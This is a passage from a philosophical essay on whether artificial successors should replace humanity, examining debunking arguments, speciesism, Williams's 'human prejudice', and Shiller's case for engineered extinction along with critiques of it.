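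Jaquet has used arguments of this kind against speciesism. One paper argues that the intuition that humans matter more comes from tribalism. An earlier one, *A debunking argument against speciesism* (2019), attributes it to the discomfort of people who think it wrong to harm animals needlessly but eat them anyway. Believing that animals don't count for much makes these people feel better. This explanation doesn't apply directly to machines, since people don't eat them, but people who keep conscious machines as unpaid servants might one day find a similar belief convenient.

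Tribalism fits the succession debate better, but it doesn't fully explain loyalty to all eight billion humans, because for most of our history rival tribes were human too. If people now want the whole species to survive, culture and reflection must have extended tribal loyalty far beyond the tribe, as Richards thought they had.

### Whether debunking spares the successionists

Singer has used a debunking argument selectively, against moral intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism. Most people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save the five. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggested that people recoil from the push because close-range violence is old enough for evolution to have shaped our response to it, whereas killing from a distance is recent. Singer argued that it makes no moral difference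 whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. He thinks impartial concern for everyone survives this kind of criticism, because evolution can explain why we help relatives and people who will help us in return, but not why we should help everybody equally.

That would suit successionists well. Partiality to humans would fall and impartial benevolence would remain, which might prefer a world of happier machines.

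Kahane answers with the example of a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that this is arbitrary, since his own grass is nothing special, and that he ought to count all the grass in the world. But if counting some grass is pointless, so is counting all of it. Likewise, if evolution discredits our concern for those close to us, extending that concern to everyone doesn't justify it.

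Oddly, Singer's test also partly protects a preference for humans over successor beings. If impartial benevolence survives debunking because selection wouldn't have favoured it, then loyalty to humanity as a whole survives to some extent for the same reason. But if Kahane is right that extending a discredited feeling more widely can't rescue it, both are in doubt.

Impartial benevolence also needs some idea of what is good for the beings it covers. Kahane considers the belief that pain is bad among the most obvious targets for debunking, because animals that didn't mind pain would soon have died of their injuries. In *Evolution and impartiality*, Kahane (2014) presents this as a dilemma for Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. Either their argument against partiality works and we must also give up the belief that suffering is bad, or that belief can be defended and their argument fails.

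Debunkers might answer that we know pain is bad by feeling it, whatever caused us to evolve the feeling. That seems a good answer. But a father could similarly say that knowing his daughter well shows him why she matters to him, whatever part selection played. If close acquaintance can justify one conviction despite its evolutionary origins, debunkers have to explain why it can't justify the other.

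The other values that successionists appeal to have evolutionary explanations that are at least as plausible. Curiosity helps animals find food, so selection may explain why Moravec values the growth of knowledge. The urge to expand, which accelerationists honour, is roughly what we would expect in creatures whose ancestors all reproduced. Hanson's argument is the most vulnerable to this objection because he openly appeals to an evolved habit of indulging one's descendants. A successionist can't tell people to trust that habit and then to distrust their attachment to humans because it evolved.

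Sharon Street extends the argument to all our values. According to Kahane, she thinks selection has shaped them so thoroughly that people who believe in objective values, which hold whatever anyone's attitudes are, must either claim that selection somehow tracked those values or admit that it didn't. The first is hard to believe, because only practical success counted in selection. If the second is true, most of our judgments about value are probably wrong. Darwin had remarked that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street concludes that values aren't objective.

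Evolution may not explain so much, since values differ considerably between cultures and centuries. Kahane grants this, but thinks that even a partial purge of evolved beliefs would remove many basic ones about pleasure, pain and death, and that what survived would look "more Nietzsche than Singer". The surviving beliefs might not include any reason to build successors.

The argument also works only against people who believe in objective values. Someone who claims only that humans matter *to us* has not claimed anything that natural selection could have misled them about. Bernard Williams held a view like this.

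### Williams and the aliens

Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) gives a sympathetic account of Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). Williams starts from the thought that the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important to it, including us. It doesn't follow that humans are unimportant, because they matter to other humans, who are the ones asking whether humans matter. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent those people are.

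Critics of speciesism usually say that what matters is not species but something else, such as reason or the capacity to suffer. Williams asks why those properties matter and others don't. If they matter because we care about them, then humans matter for the same reason. If the critic replies that a world containing them is simply better, Williams suspects that the critic still imagines the universe "cheering on" the properties we happen to have.

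Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and morally better than we are, and who conclude that removing us would improve the world. He thinks his opponents might have to help the aliens, since they would see any reluctance of their own as another self-serving prejudice. He compares those who resist to a people defending its culture against conquerors who want to absorb it. When the arguments run out, he says, one question remains: "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) retells this passage.

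Singer answered that he would be "on the side that does what is right". He thinks we should accept the verdict if a fair and far-sighted judge found that only our removal could prevent much greater injustice and misery, though he considers such a case far-fetched. Julian Savulescu, another critic, said that people could resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this doesn't address the question, which was whether morality permits resistance. Savulescu also says we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

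Singer's answer is consistent, but it assumes that loyalty has no weight in deciding what is right, which is the point in dispute. The aliens' plan is also hard to reconcile with their goodness. Speaking of Research, a group that defends experiments on animals, expects that a truly moral civilization would adopt a rule of not interfering with humans. A successor's demand that we disappear would be some evidence that it wasn't as good as it claimed.

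Williams's argument has weak points as well. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, points out that critics of speciesism don't need to take the universe's point of view any more than he does. A human can judge from a human point of view that a chimpanzee's pain matters as much as her own. So Williams has shown that a preference for humans is intelligible, but not that people who lack it are confused.

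The worse difficulty is that racists also appeal to loyalty. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) describe two people drowning on the left of a pier and one on the right, with time to save only one side. You may save the one on the right if he is your brother, but not merely because he has the same skin colour as you. They conclude that partiality is justified only by an attachment that is itself valuable, so anyone defending a preference for humans has to say what is valuable about belonging to humanity.

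One possible reason to treat a preference for humans differently from a preference for white people is that humans bring one another up, look after one another in old age, and depend on languages and institutions that earlier humans left them. White people as such have no comparable shared life that excludes other people. But by this reasoning, machines that joined in this shared life for long enough would begin to have the same claim. Grau would probably not object. He thinks the "human" we care about is an everyday idea and not a biologist's category, so if half our neighbours turned out to be made of silicon, we would still count them as human.

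Pugh and colleagues think that partiality for humanity could at most set limits on enhancement, partly because improving human nature isn't the same as replacing it entirely. Successionists can't use that reply, because they do intend to replace humans entirely.

### Panickssery's family

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery defends partiality toward humans without a theory of what makes it valuable. She grants that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to successors replacing humans because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not want her relatives killed or sterilized to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people.

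The newcomers in her example are human, so her refusal can't be speciesist. Most people would share it, including those who think that a pig's pain counts as much as a person's. G. A. Cohen, whose view Pugh and colleagues discuss, held that we have reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. Knocking down the Great Pyramid to build a finer one in its place would be strange. Cohen allowed that a large enough gain could outweigh this reason, but a person can object to being replaced, which gives her a stronger claim to stay than a pyramid has.

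Panickssery would accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the last and endorsed it, the way apes became humans. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas grow wise and good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. In her view, even if the llamas are better, the chimpanzees have lost something that apes didn't lose by evolving into humans.

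She calls her preference hardwired, and several readers objected. One said he also had a hardwired urge to hurt people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. Another answered that such an urge interferes with the other things a person wants, while a preference for humans need not. The first replied that the preference might interfere too, since he also wanted more happiness and more kinds of mind in the world, and a world that kept all its room for humans would have less of both.

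The first reader is right that the origin of a preference doesn't justify it, but Panickssery doesn't need it to. People who marry for love don't have to show that love is good for the species, and she would have no duty to let someone replace her family even if her feelings for them had nothing to do with biology. The test is whether she would keep the preference after thinking about how it affects others. The urge to hurt people fails that test because it has victims. Refusing to be replaced doesn't harm machines that nobody has built, though it might harm machines that already existed and needed what humans were keeping from them.

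The first reader also pointed out that love isn't limited to relatives. He doubted that people from really bad families feel much family instinct, and he thought people might one day create beings they loved more than they love humans. If so, they could leave those beings their savings, but their love wouldn't oblige their neighbours to disappear.

### What equal consideration would require

Suppose these defences fail, and people must give the interests of conscious machines exactly the same weight as their own. It would then be wrong to torture such a machine for fun, or to delete one because storing it was a nuisance. If a power cut forced a hospital to choose between a conscious machine and a human patient, the staff couldn't choose the patient merely because she was human.

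But equal weight also protects humans. A woman's interests in staying alive, raising her children and having a say in how she is governed would count as much as a machine's similar interests. A successor that ignored her interests because she was human would itself be speciesist.

A successionist who argues from equal consideration to surrender must add that people are always obliged to do whatever satisfies the most interests, however much they lose by it. That rule might require humans to make way if there were enough machines, or if machines could enjoy life far more than we can. But the rule comes from utilitarianism, and Darwin's work doesn't support it. A successionist who wants people to build machines that don't yet exist must also claim that it is a loss when a happy being never comes to exist, and the fossil record provides no evidence about that either.

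Someone who rejects the rule can take the machines' interests as seriously as her own and still keep what is hers. If your neighbour is cleverer and happier than you and would enjoy your garden more, you don't have to give it to him. You should still give his interests their due, for example by not playing the drums all night and by helping him if his house catches fire.

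## The case for replacement that does not rest on evolution

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes a case for replacing humanity in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). His case rests roughly on the idea that keeping your garden would seem selfish if your neighbour needed it badly and you would lose almost nothing by giving it up.

### Shiller's argument

1. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
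2. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, but without human frailties and vices.
3. The same land, energy and materials would support much better lives if they went to these beings.
4. Humans could die out gradually and in relative comfort.
5. So humans should engineer their own extinction and leave their resources to artificial successors.

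In the paper, Shiller uses evolution only to explain why human lives go badly. On this account, selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive rather than traits that made them happy, so people age, treat one another cruelly and want things they can't have. These defects would support replacement just as much if people had acquired them in some other way.

Shiller defends (1) by comparing it with a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't do great harm to future generations for a small gain to ourselves. Suppose that people in 2200 would have a well-being level of 40 if we burned coal freely and 70 if we conserved it. The two policies would lead different couples to meet and have different children, so nobody born after the coal-burning could say it had made her worse off, since she wouldn't exist without it. If burning the coal is still wrong, he reasons, it must be because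 we ought not to choose lower well-being over higher. By the same principle, we ought to choose machines at 100 over humans at 70.

Burning the coal may instead be wrong because we owe future people a decent life, and floods and failed harvests would keep many of them from having one. We could then condemn the coal-burning and still have children at 70 instead of building machines at 100. But this explanation permits burning the coal if everyone in 2200 would still live decently, only less well than they might have. Anyone who thinks that would also be wrong has to take Shiller's principle seriously.

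Shiller also draws on Julian Savulescu's view that parents should choose the child they expect to have the best life, out of the children they could have. If one of the possible children is artificial and would have a better life than the others, the principle seems to favour that child. Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, thinks the principle demands too much, because parents' interests matter as well and parents who feel they have sacrificed everything may look after a child less well. He prefers the rule that responsible parents try to give any child they bring into the world a *good enough* life, which human children could have even if machines had better ones.

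Balistreri sees an exception to this reply. If machines came to hold every important job and office, human children might have no prospect of a satisfying life, and people who wanted a child might have to prefer an artificial one. But this exception applies only after people have let machines displace humans, so it is also a reason to prevent that displacement.

### Three objections and a modest conclusion

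Shiller considers the objection that imperfections make human lives better because overcoming difficulties gives those lives depth. He answers that designers could give artificial beings whichever imperfections are good for them, even gambling problems or a habit of failing in love. He argues that humans are unlikely to have ended up with the ideal amount of misery by luck, and points out that parents don't teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later.

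He argues against improving humans instead, because building a good life from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair. He adds that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. The second point seems stronger, since it would hold however much medicine improved.

A third objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas and blue whales do. Shiller thinks artificial communities could be more varied than human ones, and that it may be unfair to create people with worse lives for variety's sake. He adds that a token number of humans could remain in small communities. That is a large concession, because the argument then no longer requires extinction and becomes one about how to divide resources.

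His conclusion is also milder than the phrase "engineer our own extinction" suggests. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation being smaller than the last. He says he is "neither affirming nor denying" that people have an obligation to do this, and that they may do nothing wrong by refusing. He argues only that replacement is the "good and decent thing" for the species to do. His is the best-known philosophical argument for replacement that doesn't rely on evolution, and it isn't meant to establish a duty either.

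### Successors as an insurance policy

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value. They would turn to artificial successors only if a threat such as runaway climate change or an incurable virus were about to wipe people out. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a seriously ill girl wants the robot Klara to learn to imitate her daughter well enough to replace her if she dies. Lavazza and Vilaça imagine robots that copy particular people in this way, with a machine-learning system choosing which people and traits to pass on, because they doubt that humanity could settle that by voting.

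Lavazza and Vilaça also discuss a dispute between Richard Kraut and Timothy Murphy. Kraut argued that we should keep humanity going because human life benefits those who live it. Murphy replied that this could become a reason for human extinction if descendants quite unlike us could enjoy greater benefits. Shiller's argument is much like the one Murphy had in mind. Lavazza and Vilaça avoid it because they want to rescue value that already exists rather than produce as much value as possible.

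In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) calls Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal an "insurance policy" and worries that the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* that their approach is compatible with trying prevention first. Erler also asks how much good the proposal would do, which is harder to answer.

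Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would probably not be conscious in the way humans are, but would still preserve part of what is valuable about humanity. The robots could add to knowledge and behave well, as Klara does when, for the girl's sake, she gives up a component she needs. They might also restart life from chemicals and eventually produce beings like us.

Erler suggests testing this by imagining that doctors offer you many extra years of life, which you would spend like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything. You might learn whole encyclopaedias or write a great novel that no one, including you, would ever consciously read. He thinks few people would want those years, and for the same reason he doubts that a world of systems like AlphaZero, making brilliant discoveries with no conscious being to notice them, would have much value.

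That seems right, and it leaves only the hope that the robots might restart life. But they would then matter the way a seed bank does, for what might grow later. Erler thinks we would have much stronger reasons to create successors if they were conscious. If they also carried on our memories and characters, humanity might even disappear while the people who made it up continued to exist, which he calls a "benign" extinction. He isn't persuaded by the theory of personal identity this would require.

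### What makes extinction bad

Some of this disagreement is about extinction itself. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Émile Torres (2025) separates Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Torres also sorts views on extinction into three groups by what they imply about each.

| View | What matters | A painless, voluntary replacement would be |
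|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Only the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out | Not bad, but nothing to aim for |
| Further-loss | Also the future happiness, art or knowledge that would be lost | Bad, unless the successors carried on what matters |
| Pro-extinctionist | A world without humans is better than one with them | An improvement |

Lavazza and Vilaça hold a further-loss view, since they want to save some of what extinction would destroy. Shiller is harder to classify, because he wants humans to die out so that the resources can go to better lives, which an empty planet wouldn't achieve. Torres points out that "human extinction" has several meanings, which can lead to conflicting conclusions about which future is best. Nick Bostrom, for example, defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and by that definition Shiller isn't proposing human extinction.

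In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) objects that Torres gives no clear criteria for treating these three views as the main ones. He also rightly objects to Torres linking the paper Vilaça wrote with Lavazza to "digital eugenics", since that paper considers successors only for a case in which humans are dying out anyway. The classification is still useful because it shows that people can think a painless replacement would do no harm without thinking that anyone should bring it about.

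### From "better" to "obligatory"

Even if a world of artificial successors would be better, Shiller's principle asks us to bring it about only if our loss is "comparatively low". But nearly any loss will look low compared with the benefit, since successors might flourish for millions of years. If giving up the human future took 10 units of well-being from each of eight billion people, the total loss would be 80 billion. If 100 billion successors each lived 5 units better than the humans they replaced, the gain would be 500 billion. If people were forced to go along and lost 50 units each instead of 10, the total loss would be 400 billion, which is still less than the gain, so this arithmetic would favour forced replacement too.

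Shiller rejects force, so he must think existing people have claims that a large benefit to others doesn't simply override. The right to have children, which he mentions, is a good example. If he means instead that the harm to existing people must be small in absolute terms, he has to show that it would be. He expects the last humans to have one another and their artificial progeny for company. Some might be content with that, but a woman who had hoped for grandchildren, or who had spent her life keeping her people's language alive, would lose a great deal.

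Consent is a further difficulty, because people can decide only for themselves not to have children. If 99% of eight billion people stopped having children and the other 80 million grew in number by 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 460 years. A voluntary programme would therefore end humanity only if practically everyone took part, generation after generation. If taking part were an obligation, every couple who wanted a child and had one would be doing wrong.

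Adding up well-being can also justify replacing us with successors whose lives are hardly good at all. *Eigenism* (2026) adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, comparing a billion humans who live joyfully with a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. If each human life is worth 100 units and each AI life 0.01, the human total is 100 billion units and the AI total is a trillion. Parfit called this kind of result the "Repugnant Conclusion". Shiller avoids it by requiring the successors' lives to be much better than ours. But quality can't be all that matters, or a single blissful machine would be preferable to eight billion happy people. Philosophers have looked for a theory that avoids both results since Parfit wrote about the problem in 1984, but they haven't agreed on one, so this kind of reasoning is a poor basis for an irreversible decision.

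*Eigenism* recommends asking how new lives would relate to those that already exist, and gives individuals more weight when they bring something irreplaceable to the group. This would count against creating vast numbers of interchangeable AIs. But measuring moral weight this way is risky, because a refugee whose skills and history resemble those of a thousand others matters as much as anyone else.

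But some of what we value may depend on humans existing. In *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest. People who want a forest to last must keep planting trees in it, but they needn't want more forests or as many trees as possible. On this view, we can have a reason to continue humanity that isn't a reason to maximise anything, and so doesn't become a reason to replace humanity.

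Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. She thinks humanity would end if a virus took away everyone's ability to reason, even though the species survived. She admits that anyone who includes bodies in the definition has to explain why they matter, and suggests, following Bernard Williams, that they matter to *us*. She concludes that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than humans simply going extinct.

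That goes too far. If a virus were certain to kill everyone next year, it would surely be better to leave happy, conscious machines behind than an empty planet. Her reasons count against Shiller's recommendation to choose replacement when humans could carry on. They count much less against Lavazza and Vilaça's insurance policy.

All of this assumes that the machines would be conscious. Shiller takes for granted that people could build conscious machines, but calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know we had succeeded. Suppose the human world is worth 50 units per person, and would be replaced by ten times as many machines, each worth 100 units if conscious and nothing if not. Replacement then has the higher expected value if the chance that the machines are conscious is above 5%. At 6%, someone who maximised expected value would accept a 94% chance of replacing humanity with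 machines that feel nothing. She could instead wait and learn more, and would probably still be able to choose replacement later.

Finding out whether a machine is conscious may be hard. Schneider and Turner have proposed testing a machine by asking, among other things, whether it thinks of itself as something other than its physical self, and by seeing how it handles ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies. Lavazza and Vilaça think that advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented them. These models are trained on a great deal of human writing about souls and body-swapping, so passing would be little evidence of consciousness.

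### Fitter successors and happier ones

People who imagine successors often make them both fitter and happier than humans, which makes it hard to tell which quality matters. Two hypothetical cases separate fitness from happiness. In both, humans have died out voluntarily and in comfort.

- **The champions.** Machines like those in Erler's example repair and copy themselves, and would beat any rival to energy and materials. None of them is conscious.
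- **The Klaras.** Conscious robots live long, affectionate and interesting lives, better than most human ones. They always give way when somebody else wants something, so any pushy rival would soon drive them out, but so far they have none.

If greater fitness made successors more worth having, the champions' world would be better. Most people would surely choose the Klaras' world, and so would Shiller, since his argument depends on how well the successors live. A successionist who chose the champions for their fitness would also have to prefer a planet covered by an unbeatable weed to one full of happy Klaras.

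Changing one feature at a time gives the same result. If the champions became conscious and enjoyed their work, their world would be much better, even though they would be no fitter than before. Making them twice as good at driving out rivals would not improve it if they still felt nothing. The unconscious network in Bostrom's first scenario outcompetes its rivals, but it is a bad outcome because it also feels nothing.

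Some people prefer the champions for reasons other than their fitness. Lavazza and Vilaça think that knowledge has value even if unconscious machines pursue it, so they would see some good in a world where such machines made brilliant discoveries. A program that did nothing but fill every computer on Earth with copies of itself might be just as fit, but it would offer nothing to someone who values knowledge. So things other than happiness may matter in a successor, but fitness still doesn't seem to be one of them.

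Fitness affects how long successors last, which matters to anyone who cares about the Klaras. If a year of a Klara's life is worth 100 units but rivals wipe the Klaras out after 1,000 years, each place in their population yields 100,000 units. If a year of human life is worth 50 units and humans would last 10,000 years, each place in the human population yields 500,000. So even someone who accepts Shiller's whole argument should ask how the successors would cope with competition.

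Lavazza and Vilaça raise this problem themselves. They warn that robots short of energy might start to compete and become aggressive, and they doubt that a population of "kind and submissive Klaras" would make the best robot society, since people sometimes need to be assertive to live together well. Evolutionary biology could help the designers by showing which traits would survive in which conditions. The designers might then make the Klaras tougher, give them plenty of energy or keep rivals away. They would do this because they want the Klaras to survive, and knowing that the rivals would otherwise win wouldn't make them want the rivals instead.
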